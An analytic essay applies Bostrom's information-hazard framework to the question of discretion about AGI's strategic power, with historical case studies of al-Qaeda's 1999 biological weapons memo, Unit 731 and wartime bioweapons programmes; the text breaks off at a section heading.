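# Biosecurity's information-hazard reasoning and discretion about AGI

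## What is an information hazard, and how could talking about AGI be one?

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term and built a vocabulary around it. People who work on biological risk use that vocabulary when they decide which findings to publish and which worries to voice in public. Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) came to reason similarly about governments. They thought that if officials learned how much power artificial general intelligence (AGI) might give a state, they might rush to build it, so it would be safer not to tell them.

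Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could do harm directly or help someone do harm. Bostrom (2009), an earlier draft written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, has the same definition. Bostrom leaves out false information, such as a mistaken report that a drug is safe, which can kill people, because most of the ways in which falsehood does harm are obvious. He also leaves out commands, since a dictator who orders an invasion does harm by giving an order, not by informing anyone.

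Bostrom catalogues these cases without estimating how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. His paper can therefore show that a warning might do harm, but whether a particular warning did more harm than good is a factual question that needs other evidence.

### The forms in which information can do harm

Bostrom first sorts the hazards by the form in which information travels, and he names six "modes". A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable developer can flesh out without help. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb could be all the guidance a well-prepared physicist needed, and just showing that a bomb works makes it more likely that someone else will copy it successfully. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention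 to a potent idea or fact, even one that anybody can already look up.

The remaining modes are easier to miss. A template hazard comes from a model that others copy, as when people pick up a bad role model's habits without noticing. A signaling hazard comes from what a message reveals about its sender. For example, serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks because they fear looking like cranks themselves, and the subject then goes unstudied. An evocation hazard comes from how information is presented. A vivid account of an event can set off a reaction in a reader that a dry account would not.

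Bostrom also sorts the hazards by the kind of damage they do. Two of these categories matter for AGI. An enemy hazard is the risk that information makes an actual or potential enemy stronger. His main example is military research, where a country invents a weapon, the design leaks, and an enemy uses it against that country in the next war. He concludes that a country far ahead in conventional weapons might be unwise to rush towards a fission bomb, because leaks will erode its lead and both sides will reach a more destructive kind of war sooner.

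A development hazard is the risk that progress in some field gives people new capabilities that cause harm, regardless of who their rivals are. The standard example is the basic physics research that laid the foundations for the atomic bomb. Bostrom concedes that the line between the two categories is vague and that one technology can fall under both.

AGI could do harm of the enemy kind if a hostile state built it and used it to dominate others, and of the development kind if any builder, hostile or friendly, lost control of it. Bostrom counts a general AI with reasoning powers beyond those of humans as an existential risk. The risk of losing control changes who counts as a dangerous listener. Someone who fears only the hostile state can speak freely to a friendly one, but someone who fears a careless builder has a reason to keep quiet in front of every government, including their own.

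### Why a warning might help an adversary

The attention hazard is the least intuitive of the six modes because it implies that repeating a published fact can be dangerous. Bostrom's argument begins with an adversary who has countless ways to do harm and cannot investigate them all, so a large part of his work is finding out which would serve him best. If his intended victims concentrate their public discussion and defensive effort on one type of attack, they do part of that search for him. In Bostrom's example, a society that talks mostly about defending itself against viruses may signal to an adversary that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. The more accurately the defenders identify their own weak points, the more their conclusions help the adversary.

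Discussing a fact can be hazardous even if it has already been published. An adversary may have access to the fact for years without noticing it among many others, and each further discussion draws more attention to it. Bostrom suggests that the amount of "buzz" around an idea is one indication of how much there is to gain from it.

Bostrom argues this from theory and offers no historical case of an adversary who chose a weapon in this way. Writers on biosecurity usually point to a 1999 al-Qaeda message whose author credited the group's enemies with drawing its attention to biological weapons. Silence helps only if the adversary had missed or underrated the option before the warning, hears the warning and believes it, and is able to act on it. His gain must also exceed whatever the defenders gain by discussing the threat openly, which is usually the reason they raised it.

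### Bostrom's own limits on the argument

Bostrom heavily qualifies the argument. The first difficulty is that silence can itself reveal information. Clumsy attempts to suppress a discussion often backfire, because an adversary who notices one may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

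Policies that restrict information have often served special interests. Bostrom quotes an explanation from Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote on secrecy in national security. People inside a culture of secrecy gain status and power from information only they may see, so they naturally consider publication dangerous. Kantrowitz held that openness makes a country stronger even in purely military terms, at least in peacetime and even if its rivals stay secretive. Much the same concern applies to AI, since a developer who hides information about AGI from officials also prevents them from regulating the developer.

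Bostrom writes of information hazards that "in many cases, the best response is no response". The benefits of information may be so large that society invests too little in it even after accounting for the hazards, and ignorance is often more dangerous. When a response is needed, people can simply put less effort into discovering or spreading certain information, rather than suppressing it. When the danger comes from partial information, the remedy may be to supply the rest. Bostrom has markets and ideologies in mind there, but the point applies well to AGI. An official who hears that AGI is powerful, but not that its builders might lose control of it, has partial information.

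The paper ends without recommending a policy. Bostrom sketches two opposite responses, which are to promote some fields of knowledge and impede others, or to remain committed to free inquiry and accept the resulting harms. He says it is not easy to tell which is better. He adds that the strongest reason for the second may itself be an information hazard, since norms of truthfulness are fragile and convenient exceptions could erode them.

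### What discretion about AGI withholds

Most people in this debate use "AGI" to mean AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. OpenAI's charter, quoted in the forum post *AGI Hype*, defines it in more economic terms as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Neither definition mentions military power, so a person can believe that AGI is coming without believing that it would let its owner dominate everyone else.

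Discretion about AGI means choosing not to tell governments or the public how strategically important AGI might be, for fear of what they would do with the idea. It differs from ordinary secrecy about AI research, in which a laboratory withholds technical results, such as a training method or the files of a finished model, in the hope that rivals will be unable to build the same thing. Those results are data hazards in Bostrom's scheme. Someone who practises discretion about AGI may have no technical results to hide, and withholds the claim that AGI would give its owner decisive power. This claim doesn't teach anyone how to build AGI, but it might make people want to build it more. It is an idea hazard for an official who has never heard it and an attention hazard for one who has.

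Research on AI races has mostly studied what happens when competitors learn how far along each of them is. *AI race*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, summarises the best-known model, by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and the probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's *s*. Cutting safety therefore improves a team's chance of winning but makes a win more dangerous. In this model, risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later game-theoretic paper, complicates this result. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, while teams that discover they are close may keep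 cutting safety to get ahead. Openness about capabilities can therefore raise or lower risk.

The claim of decisive power would affect a different part of the first model, the payoff from losing. In that model, a team gets 1 if it wins, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins, where *e* stands for enmity. A government convinced that the loser will be at the winner's mercy behaves as though *e* were close to 1. It then sees losing as about as bad as a disaster, so it has little reason to take precautions that lower its odds of winning. The EA Forum entry lists this as a separate hazard, since public figures who describe AI as a winner-take-all contest may make cooperation harder and conflict worse.

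The claim is already public. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a sceptical commentary from the University of Pennsylvania, quotes a popular essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner says AGI will give "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage". It also quotes the scenario *AI 2027*, in which defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". It is too late to keep the idea from getting out, so discretion can only mean declining to repeat it or to press it on officials. The attention-hazard argument makes that seem worth doing.

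Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, and nobody knows whether the claim that AGI would give decisive power is true. If it is false, spreading it is harmful in the way other errors are, and the remedy is to correct it in public. Only people who think the claim is true, or probably true, face the dilemma that discretion is supposed to solve.

### The case for discretion in four premises

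*International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), an essay by Brian Tomasik for the Center on Long-Term Risk, is an early explicit statement of the worry. Tomasik had been writing in favour of international cooperation on AI when a friend pointed out that wide knowledge of a possible arms race might lead governments to start one earlier, leaving less time for work on safety. Tomasik called this an information hazard. He also mentioned the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for the most optimistic member of a group to decide for everyone when any member can act alone.

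1. Governments do not yet believe that AGI would give its owner decisive power, or do not believe it firmly enough to act on it, and the visible progress of AI would not soon convince them anyway.
2. What people working on AI say to officials and to the public can bring governments to that belief, or bring them to it earlier.
3. Governments that hold the belief will mostly respond by racing, with more money, more speed and less care, and seldom with restraint or agreements.
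4. The harm from that response is greater than the cost of silence, which includes lost chances to regulate AI, to negotiate over it and to prepare for it.

The argument works only if all four hold. The warning changes nothing if the first fails, and it may be the most useful thing anyone could offer if the third does.

Tomasik found some support for the middle two premises in a footnote by the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed runaway AI progress with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. Their consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent such AI, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power would build it first. The anecdote shows how readily people with military training see AI as a competition between countries once someone raises the subject. But this was one conversation with people who don't set budgets, and the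 arms race was Chalmers's own extrapolation.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give a reason to doubt the third premise. They start by assuming that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would confer a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. These assumptions might lead the United States to race for superintelligence, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they also imply a race would raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the system and of damage to liberal democracy. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint if it can be confident that the other will hold back too. If they are right, a government that thought the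 reasoning through would look for an agreement. The third premise then depends on governments seeing the power of superintelligence but not the danger, or on their failing to trust each other. Either is easy to imagine, but neither follows from the claim of decisive power alone.

Tomasik himself guessed that the danger of talking was small. He noted that very powerful AI was already familiar from popular films. This counts against the first premise, but only weakly, because knowing about AI from films is very different from deciding to fund it. Against the third premise, he argued that governments which think about AI decades ahead have time to negotiate and less reason to panic, though this argument weakens as AGI comes to look closer. Against the fourth, he argued that nobody can design inspections or limits for a technology that governments do not know about, and that vague appeals for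 world harmony persuade fewer people than a concrete account of the race they are meant to prevent.

He also observed that most analysts of military arms races discuss them openly and seem to see no hazard in doing so. He gave this little weight, because officials who think such talk is dangerous would not say so in public, so outsiders would hear only from the minority who disagree.

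## Did Western warnings lead al-Qaeda to biological weapons?

Writers on biosecurity cite a 1999 message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, as an example of an attention hazard. In it, he told a colleague that the group had noticed certain weapons only because its enemies repeatedly expressed concern about them. In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), a monograph for the US Army War College, Milton Leitenberg took the remark as proof that American officials had provoked the interest they were warning about. He makes a strong case that the officials exaggerated the threat, but the evidence that they caused al-Qaeda's interest is much weaker.

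### The message on the computer

Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought two computers in Kabul for $1,100 in late 2001. Someone had stolen them from al-Qaeda's central office on 12 November, the night before the city fell, according to ArtsJournal's (2004) account of Cullison's article in the *Atlantic*. Al-Zawahiri had been the main user of the desktop, which held nearly a thousand text documents dating back to 1997. The Taipei Times (2002) reported that these included memos on a chemical and biological weapons programme. According to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, the *Journal* said American officials had confirmed that the files were authentic, but an intelligence official would tell the Associated Press only that al-Qaeda appeared to have used the computer. The writers who disagree about what the message means all treat it as genuine.

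René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reproduce long extracts from a message al-Zawahiri wrote on 15 April 1999 to Mohammed Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. Al-Zawahiri had just read most of a book on biological weapons. He reported from it that the enemy had been thinking about these weapons since before the First World War, that they were as destructive as nuclear weapons, and that defending against them was very difficult. Yet al-Qaeda had become aware of them, he wrote, only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" that people could make them simply, from materials that were easy to get.

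He then reminded Atef that, as they had already discussed, finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed. In the meantime, he said, they should search for themselves. He attached a list of references from the book and asked Atef to find someone who could obtain them. The list included articles from *Science*, *The Journal of Immunology* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, and the books *Tomorrow's Weapons*, *Peace or Pestilence* and *Chemical Warfare*. Leitenberg guesses that the book was a 1973 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which hoped to see such weapons abolished.

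Al-Zawahiri said that public expressions of concern in the West drew his attention to biological weapons. He then turned to the Western scientific and historical literature to learn more. Restricting either kind of material would have done nothing about the other.

It is unclear which weapons al-Zawahiri meant by "them". Leitenberg inserts "biological weapons" in brackets after the word. The journalist Peter Bergen, in a passage of his book on bin Laden that the website 911plus reproduces, inserts "chemical and biological" instead. Bergen's reading fits the text better, since one of the books on the list is about chemical warfare, but al-Zawahiri also writes specifically about germs. Al-Qaeda had other reasons to know about chemical weapons by 1999, so if the remark covers both kinds, al-Zawahiri can hardly have meant literally that nobody in the group had thought of them before.

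### From a small budget to an abandoned laboratory

According to Pita and Gunaratna, Atef and al-Zawahiri started their programme in May 1999, code-named it "al-Zabadi" ("Yogurt") and gave it between $2,000 and $4,000. That was less than six times the $756 mobile-phone bill that al-Zawahiri demanded a subordinate explain, in a memo quoted in History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* (2004). The two men seem to have worked first on a chemical weapon rather than a biological one, and Leitenberg reports that al-Zawahiri dismissed this work after several months as "wasted effort and money".

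The search for a specialist turned up Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a Pakistani government research council. Rauf had the professional standing to visit a laboratory in Europe and collect material from scientific conferences, and he reported to al-Zawahiri by letter. The letters mostly report failures. He couldn't obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax or vaccines to protect the staff, and he kept asking for more money. Pita and Gunaratna, who interviewed members of the intelligence service that had questioned Rauf, say that al-Zawahiri grew unhappy with his results and attitude and dismissed him in 2000.

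Al-Qaeda then turned to an allied group in Southeast Asia, Jemaah Islamiyah, which supplied Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree from California State University in Sacramento. Sufaat took over the work at a laboratory in Kandahar and spent several months there in 2001. The American-led invasion that October forced him to abandon it, and Malaysian police arrested him in December.

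Sources still disagree about how far the two men got. Leitenberg, in *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, calls the work "extremely incompetent" and says that it had barely begun. A US presidential commission on intelligence found in March 2005 that the programme had been more advanced than analysts had assumed. It cited reports that al-Qaeda had grown an unnamed "Agent X", but warned that they might be unreliable. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, states as fact that Rauf and Sufaat obtained anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped them.

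The sceptics have the better evidence. Rauf's letters come from inside the programme, and he had no reason to falsely tell his paymaster that he had failed. The reports of success come from classified sources that the commission doubted, and from Sufaat, who told al-Qaeda's leaders that his work was going well and had a strong incentive to say so. A member of the commission told Leitenberg that people should be as sceptical of the intelligence about al-Qaeda's biological work as of the earlier claims about Iraq's. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the American forces in Afghanistan, said in February 2002 that searches of more than 110 sites had found no evidence that al-Qaeda had made a chemical or biological weapon.

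### Leitenberg's thesis and the bag of sugar

Leitenberg's monograph is mainly an attack on how American officials and experts described bioterrorism between 1995 and 2001. He quotes the catchphrase of those years, "It's not a matter of whether; just when", and a 1997 report in which a Pentagon advisory board wrote that chemical and biological agents were relatively easy to obtain and that a user needed no large or expensive facilities. In his view, such statements credited terrorist groups that had never shown any competence in microbiology with the abilities of states. He writes that the statements were also "almost certainly the single greatest factor" in provoking terrorist groups' interest in biological weapons, to the extent that they had any. He says that al-Qaeda's most senior leaders responded to statements by US officials in 1996 and 1997.

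Leitenberg repeated the charge in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (2009), which says that a steady stream of predictions has in effect explained to terrorists why these weapons would be useful to them, so that an attack might come "sooner rather than later". So far this has not happened. Harmouch thinks the danger is growing but acknowledges that al-Qaeda has never carried out a successful attack of this kind on the United States. She credits American intelligence and military pressure, while Leitenberg would credit the difficulty of the task.

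The best support for the thesis is the wording of al-Zawahiri's message. He wrote that the enemy feared these weapons because they were easy to make, the same reason American officials had been giving. Nothing shows that he had read the Pentagon report or any other particular statement, but the theme was common enough by then that he could have come across it in the news.

Retellings of the story often blame one person. On 16 November 1997 William Cohen, then US Secretary of Defense, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on ABC television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. Leitenberg calls the prediction greatly exaggerated and writes that al-Zawahiri's remark refers to this broadcast.

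The evidence that al-Zawahiri was referring to Cohen is poor. Al-Zawahiri named neither Cohen nor any broadcast. Leitenberg attributes the connection to "other information", and his endnote cites a personal communication from someone he doesn't identify and a page of his own earlier book. Pita and Gunaratna say only that al-Zawahiri was "possibly" referring to Cohen, and they cite Leitenberg. They also cite Leitenberg's book for the allegation that searchers in Afghanistan found a photograph of Cohen with the sugar. All the published support therefore comes from Leitenberg and whoever spoke to him. Even if the photograph was there, it would show only that somebody in al-Qaeda had noticed the broadcast by the end of 2001, perhaps long after the programme began.

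The dates also fit poorly with the idea that Cohen's broadcast prompted al-Qaeda's efforts. Leitenberg writes in 2005 that the efforts began in 1997 or 1998, and in 2009 that they began in 1997. If they began in 1997, they started before the broadcast or within about six weeks of it. If they began in May 1999, as Pita and Gunaratna say, the broadcast came a year and a half earlier, which leaves plenty of time for other influences. The word "repeatedly" also fits years of official statements better than a single broadcast. The general claim about American alarm doesn't depend on Cohen and is more believable without him.

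The Carnegie Endowment reviewed the monograph in 2006 and praised Leitenberg for correcting a pervasive exaggeration of the threat, but it did not examine his claim that the exaggeration had provoked al-Qaeda. That claim depends on al-Zawahiri's remark and has much less evidence than the claim that the threat was exaggerated, which Leitenberg supports with dozens of official statements, war-game scenarios and failed programmes.

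### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda's earlier interest

George Tenet, who directed the CIA from 1997 to 2004, gave a different account in his memoirs. According to Pita and Gunaratna, he wrote that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. On this account, al-Qaeda got the idea from another group's attack, which it could learn about from worldwide news coverage without any official warning.

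Tenet and al-Zawahiri could both be right. Tenet was describing weapons of mass destruction in general, and the Tokyo attack was chemical. Aum had also spent years and a lot of money on biological weapons without success, so a terrorist who studied its record closely would have concluded that chemicals were the better choice. The Tokyo attack therefore explains why al-Qaeda might have wanted some unconventional weapon, but not why al-Zawahiri came to think that biological weapons would be simple.

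It also makes American alarm harder to isolate as a cause. In the foreword to Leitenberg's monograph, Douglas Lovelace, the director of the institute that published it, lists the discovery of Aum's biological work in 1995 as one reason Washington became preoccupied with biological weapons. The same event may therefore have both alarmed the Americans and interested al-Qaeda. If so, al-Qaeda's interest would have followed American alarm to some extent even if nobody in the group had listened to American officials.

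Other evidence dates al-Qaeda's interest in mass-casualty weapons even earlier. Pita and Gunaratna write that the organisation took formal shape in the early 1990s with a committee on weapons of mass destruction under its military committee. Harmouch describes the purchase of supposed uranium in Sudan in the 1990s for $1.5 million, several hundred times the Yogurt budget. According to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center, members "escalated" their chemical and biological programme after the group moved from Sudan to Afghanistan in 1996, which implies that the programme already existed. Little of this evidence is specifically about biological weapons, and some of it depends on the word of defectors and detainees. Still, it suggests that al-Qaeda's leaders had considered mass-casualty weapons before Americans brought them up.

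Leitenberg's claim about terrorist groups in general fits poorly with his own history of the subject. Of the three groups he describes as having seriously tried to use or develop biological agents, two did so before the wave of alarm he dates to 1995. They were the Rajneesh cult in Oregon, in 1984, and Aum Shinrikyo, starting in 1990. He traces the exaggeration back to an argument a Reagan administration official made in 1986, but gives no evidence that Aum's leaders knew of it.

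The years after 2001 also fit the thesis poorly. American alarm was far louder than in the late 1990s, and by 2009 the government had appropriated $64 billion for defence against biological weapons. If alarm were the main thing drawing terrorists to these weapons, more groups should have taken them up, but Leitenberg himself reports no public sign that any international terrorist group began such a programme in those years. The comparison is imperfect, because the United States was hunting these groups and a group in hiding cannot run a laboratory even if it wants one.

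### What the warnings could have changed

Al-Zawahiri's remark is better evidence than bin Laden's public declaration in 1998 that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty. Al-Zawahiri made it privately to a colleague, so he had no public to impress, and admitting that the enemy had to point the weapons out was slightly embarrassing.

But al-Zawahiri was also trying to persuade Atef to put people and money into a project. He may have mentioned the enemy's fear because it was a good argument for the weapon, whether or not it was how he first heard of the idea. He and Atef had been discussing the matter before he wrote. He could also have been sincere about where the idea came from and still have been wrong, particularly since he was speaking for a whole organisation. His remark also doesn't show whether al-Qaeda would have found the idea without American help. Its leaders had the news from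 Tokyo and a book of the sort found in any good library, so they probably would have, though perhaps later.

Western warnings could have led al-Qaeda to biological weapons in three senses. They might have started al-Qaeda's interest in mass-casualty weapons, directed an existing interest towards biological ones, or helped the group make them.

The case that Western warnings started al-Qaeda's interest is weak, for the reasons above. Later al-Qaeda writings also show that the group has reasons to copy its enemies' weapons regardless of what those enemies fear or what American officials say in public. Harmouch quotes a July 2023 book by Saif al-Adel, al-Qaeda's de facto leader, who argued that only possession of such weapons would deter America, Europe and Russia. A 2022 al-Qaeda text repeats a slogan common in the group's manuals, that your weapon should be the same as your enemy's. Al-Zawahiri's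 remark about the First World War suggests that he already had a similar idea in 1999.

The case that Western warnings directed al-Qaeda's interest toward biological weapons is much stronger. Al-Zawahiri said this had happened, and Bostrom described the same process. Even so, the effect was modest. American concern seems to have added biological weapons to al-Qaeda's plans without replacing anything, since the group kept seeking nuclear material and planning conventional attacks.

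The Belfer Center, presenting a study of al-Qaeda's efforts, notes that the leaders had little interest in crude toxins and poisons, although these were easier to make. They wanted to kill on a large scale, so ease of manufacture alone did not decide the choice either. American officials kept describing a weapon that was both simple to make and as deadly as a nuclear bomb, and that combination may have appealed to al-Zawahiri.

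I find no sign that the warnings helped al-Qaeda to make anything.

That would have taken trained people, money and access to dangerous organisms, and an official's televised warning provides none of these. Rauf's professional standing helped the programme more than any warning did. The open literature may have too, although the group failed even with the material it had. In a training camp near Kandahar, searchers found 11 books and 21 journal papers on pathogens or biological weapons, nearly all from the 1950s and 1960s. Leitenberg judges that half the books were too general or historical to be much practical use, but that some of the rest could have helped.

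### A warning that was partly false

Al-Zawahiri said he had learned from the enemy that these weapons were simple to make from easily available materials. Leitenberg thinks this was a gross exaggeration where terrorists were concerned, and the record supports him. Aum Shinrikyo failed despite ample funds and technical resources. Pita and Gunaratna note that even the American and Soviet state programmes, with large teams of specialists, ran into serious problems and had to give up some lines of research.

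A false claim that a weapon is easy to make is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, which people who cite the message as a classic example tend to miss. The message does correctly say that states had built biological weapons and that defence against them is hard, but al-Zawahiri took those points from a book. He credited the enemy's repeated concerns with the claim that the weapons were simple to make, which was wrong.

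Officials who said biological weapons were easy to make may have believed it. Leitenberg describes a common error in which experts judge a task's difficulty by what a competent professional would find easy. The claim can be roughly true for a scientist with decades of experience but false for a terrorist group in Kandahar. Al-Zawahiri seems to have partly understood this, because he recommended hiring a specialist. But in the same message he set a budget that only makes sense if the work is nearly as simple as he had heard.

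The exaggeration may therefore have led al-Qaeda into a fruitless programme, but one that took only a few thousand dollars and a few men's time, too little to divert the group from workable attacks. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in 1998, before the programme began, and it carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001 while the programme was under way. Encouraging fruitless work of this kind is also dangerous, because a group that keeps failing may eventually recruit someone with the necessary skills.

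Since the warning was exaggerated, officials could have corrected it by explaining that biological weapons are hard to make, and this might have put al-Qaeda off. Leitenberg in effect recommends this approach. He has published at length on al-Qaeda's programme and why it failed, and has never argued for silence about bioterrorism. He objects that officials described the threat without properly assessing it, so his work doesn't support keeping quiet about a real danger.

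### What the warnings did for defence

The warnings were meant to make the United States prepare, so any harm they caused has to be weighed against the good they did. Leitenberg reports that some people admit the exaggeration but defend it because, they say, politicians would not act and the public would not pay without it. This argument is serious. Governments do neglect dangers that nobody has made vivid, and the benefit of being able to cope with a real attack would far outweigh the harm of prompting a programme as feeble as al-Qaeda's.

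However, the large sums came after the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, which made 22 people ill and killed five of them. Congress appropriated almost $30 billion within about four years. The attacks and letters were a far stronger argument for spending than Cohen's bag of sugar had been. The effect of the earlier warnings alone is hard to judge, because a fair test would compare the five deaths with the number there would have been without the preparations of the late 1990s, which nobody knows.

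Some of the preparation was for the wrong danger. The director of the World Trade Center said in 2001 that security experts had told him to expect a chemical or biological attack. He bought protective suits and trained his staff to use them. In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins as the sender of the anthrax letters. Ivins was a scientist who had worked for 27 years at the US Army's own institute for research on infectious diseases. Years of warnings about foreign terrorists had directed attention away from people like him.

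The warnings did not uncover al-Qaeda's programme, either. The commission that reported in March 2005 found that American intelligence had only limited insight into it before the war, even though officials had been talking about bioterrorism for years. American forces reached the Kandahar laboratory because they had invaded Afghanistan after the airliner attacks of September 11.

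## Have warnings, bans or secrecy drawn states into weapons programmes?

Al-Zawahiri acted on his enemy's fears with a few thousand dollars and one microbiologist, whose work was disappointing. A state that drew the same lesson could assign thousands of people to a weapons programme. Historians and campaigners tell several stories in which a government or an officer took up a weapon because other countries feared it, banned it or kept it secret. Some have good evidence behind them, but the best-known, about a Japanese army doctor and a treaty, has very little.

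### Ishii Shiro and the Geneva Protocol

Ishii Shiro led Unit 731, a Japanese army unit that killed prisoners in experiments in occupied Manchuria and spread disease in Chinese cities. In the popular story, he became interested in biological weapons because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germs in war. He is said to have reasoned that governments were unlikely to ban a weapon that didn't work, so biological weapons must be worth having.

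Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program*, a short history from an advocacy group, presents as fact the story that Ishii took the Geneva Protocol's ban as proof that biological weapons work. In *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, Tsuneishi (2005), after thirty years of research, writes only that "it is said" that the signing of the Protocol first convinced Ishii of the need for biological weapons, and he doesn't say who said it. Neither account quotes Ishii on the point, so the story rests on later report. Tsuneishi's wording also claims less than the popular story, since an officer may decide that his country needs a banned weapon because he expects its rivals to cheat, without thinking that the ban proves the weapon works.

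Harris writes in *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era* that Ishii had come to see biological warfare as the weapon of the future by 1926, when he was finishing his doctorate in microbiology. This timing is consistent with the 1925 Geneva Protocol having prompted his interest, but Harris does not attribute Ishii's enthusiasm to the Protocol. He describes Ishii as a brilliant, unstable ultranationalist who belonged to several of the secret societies that influenced the army, and who promoted biological warfare partly to advance his own career.

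The Protocol would also have been a poor guide to whether germs made good weapons. Zanders recounts in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the treaty came out of a conference on the arms trade, where the American delegate proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. A Polish general, Kazimierz Sosnkowski, immediately asked the conference to add bacteriological warfare, which he called barbarous and a disgrace to civilisation. The delegates then spent weeks arguing mostly about gas, which armies had used on a huge scale only a few years earlier. They disagreed over whether international law already forbade it, and worried that a trade ban would leave countries without a chemical industry vulnerable to those that had one. Poland's case for including germs was moral, and it gave Ishii no reason to think that anyone had made them work as weapons.

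The treaty's terms gave him a better argument, because an army has a reason to prepare when its enemies may lawfully be preparing too. Zanders explains that the parties promised only not to use these weapons against each other. They could still develop and stockpile them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. NTI's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* therefore describes the treaty as a ban on first use. Japan signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970.

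Whatever Ishii concluded in 1925, he did not begin secret experiments until 1930, in a Tokyo laboratory, according to Harris. He had spent two years, starting in the spring of 1928, visiting research facilities in Europe and the United States. The army did not set up a dedicated biological weapons laboratory until 1932. Kajitsuka Ryuji, a senior army doctor, told Soviet interrogators in 1949 that since 1931, soon after Ishii came home, he had shared Ishii's view that Japan must prepare for biological war. According to Pacific Atrocities Education, Ishii also argued that bacteria would cost less than conventional weapons, an argument that would appeal to an army short of money with or without a treaty.

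Ishii had powerful friends as well. According to Harris, Koizumi Chikahiko, a former army surgeon general, helped him get a professorship at the army's medical college in Tokyo despite thinking him "a strange one". General Nagata Tetsuzan got him out of trouble with the law, and Araki Sadao, the war minister, also supported him. Japan's seizure of Manchuria gave Ishii a place to experiment on prisoners out of sight, and his superiors gave him 300 men and 200,000 yen to start. By the end of 1939, Tsuneishi reports, his network employed 10,045 people.

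These patrons and the conquest of Manchuria explain the programme much better than the Protocol does. At most, the Protocol gave an ambitious officer the idea a little earlier than he would otherwise have had it. France had begun research on biological weapons in the early 1920s, before any such ban existed.

If Ishii inferred that a banned weapon must be effective, he was largely wrong. In February 1941 he admitted to a superior that spreading disease deliberately was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought". His attacks in a campaign the following year caused more than 10,000 casualties and killed over 1,700 soldiers, but Tsuneishi writes that all of these victims were Japanese. The general staff then lost confidence in the weapon. The mistake still did far more harm than al-Qaeda's. An attack on the city of Ningbo in 1940 killed 106 people, and specialists widely accept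 that about 3,000 more died at the unit's main site.

### The wartime programmes and the German threat

In July 1934 Henry Wickham Steed, a former editor of *The Times*, published an article accusing Germany of secretly testing how germs would spread through the Paris Métro and the London Underground. He said his evidence came from German documents, which historians have never been able to authenticate. Maurice Hankey, secretary of the committee that planned Britain's defence, asked medical and military advisers to look into the danger. By 1936 he was chairing a committee on it, and in 1940 the government set up a biological warfare group at Porton Down, its chemical weapons station.

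American officials also feared that Germany and Japan were ahead. In 1941 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. Its committee reported in February 1942 that biological warfare was feasible and that the country should prepare for it. President Roosevelt approved a programme that spring.

Germany had no offensive programme to match these fears. When its troops occupied Paris in 1940, they found traces of the French research, and the German army assigned a bacteriologist, Heinrich Kliewe, to the subject. Hitler forbade offensive work in 1942, and Kliewe's effort stayed small. Allied scientists who followed the armies into Germany found little except defensive research. By then Britain had stockpiled a weapon to use against German livestock, and the United States had built a large research and production programme.

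This case is much stronger than Ishii's, because officials recorded their reasons at the time. But the American programme, at least, has a rival explanation. Japan's programme was real, and Chinese officials had reported its attacks to the Allies, so Washington would have had grounds to act even if it had known the truth about Germany. Some of the scientists involved also thought that nobody could design a defence without first studying the weapon, which is a reason to build a weapons laboratory whatever the enemy is doing.

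Lord Robert Cecil, a British politician and one of the founders of the League of Nations, had already proposed a way to avoid this kind of mistake. According to Zanders, he asked in 1921 for an appeal to scientists to publish all their research on war gases. Cecil argued that if every country had the same knowledge, these weapons would be impractical and therefore unlikely to be used. Governments never tried this with research on germs. If German bacteriologists had worked in the open, the British and American governments could have seen how little they were doing.

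### Soviet expansion after the American renunciation

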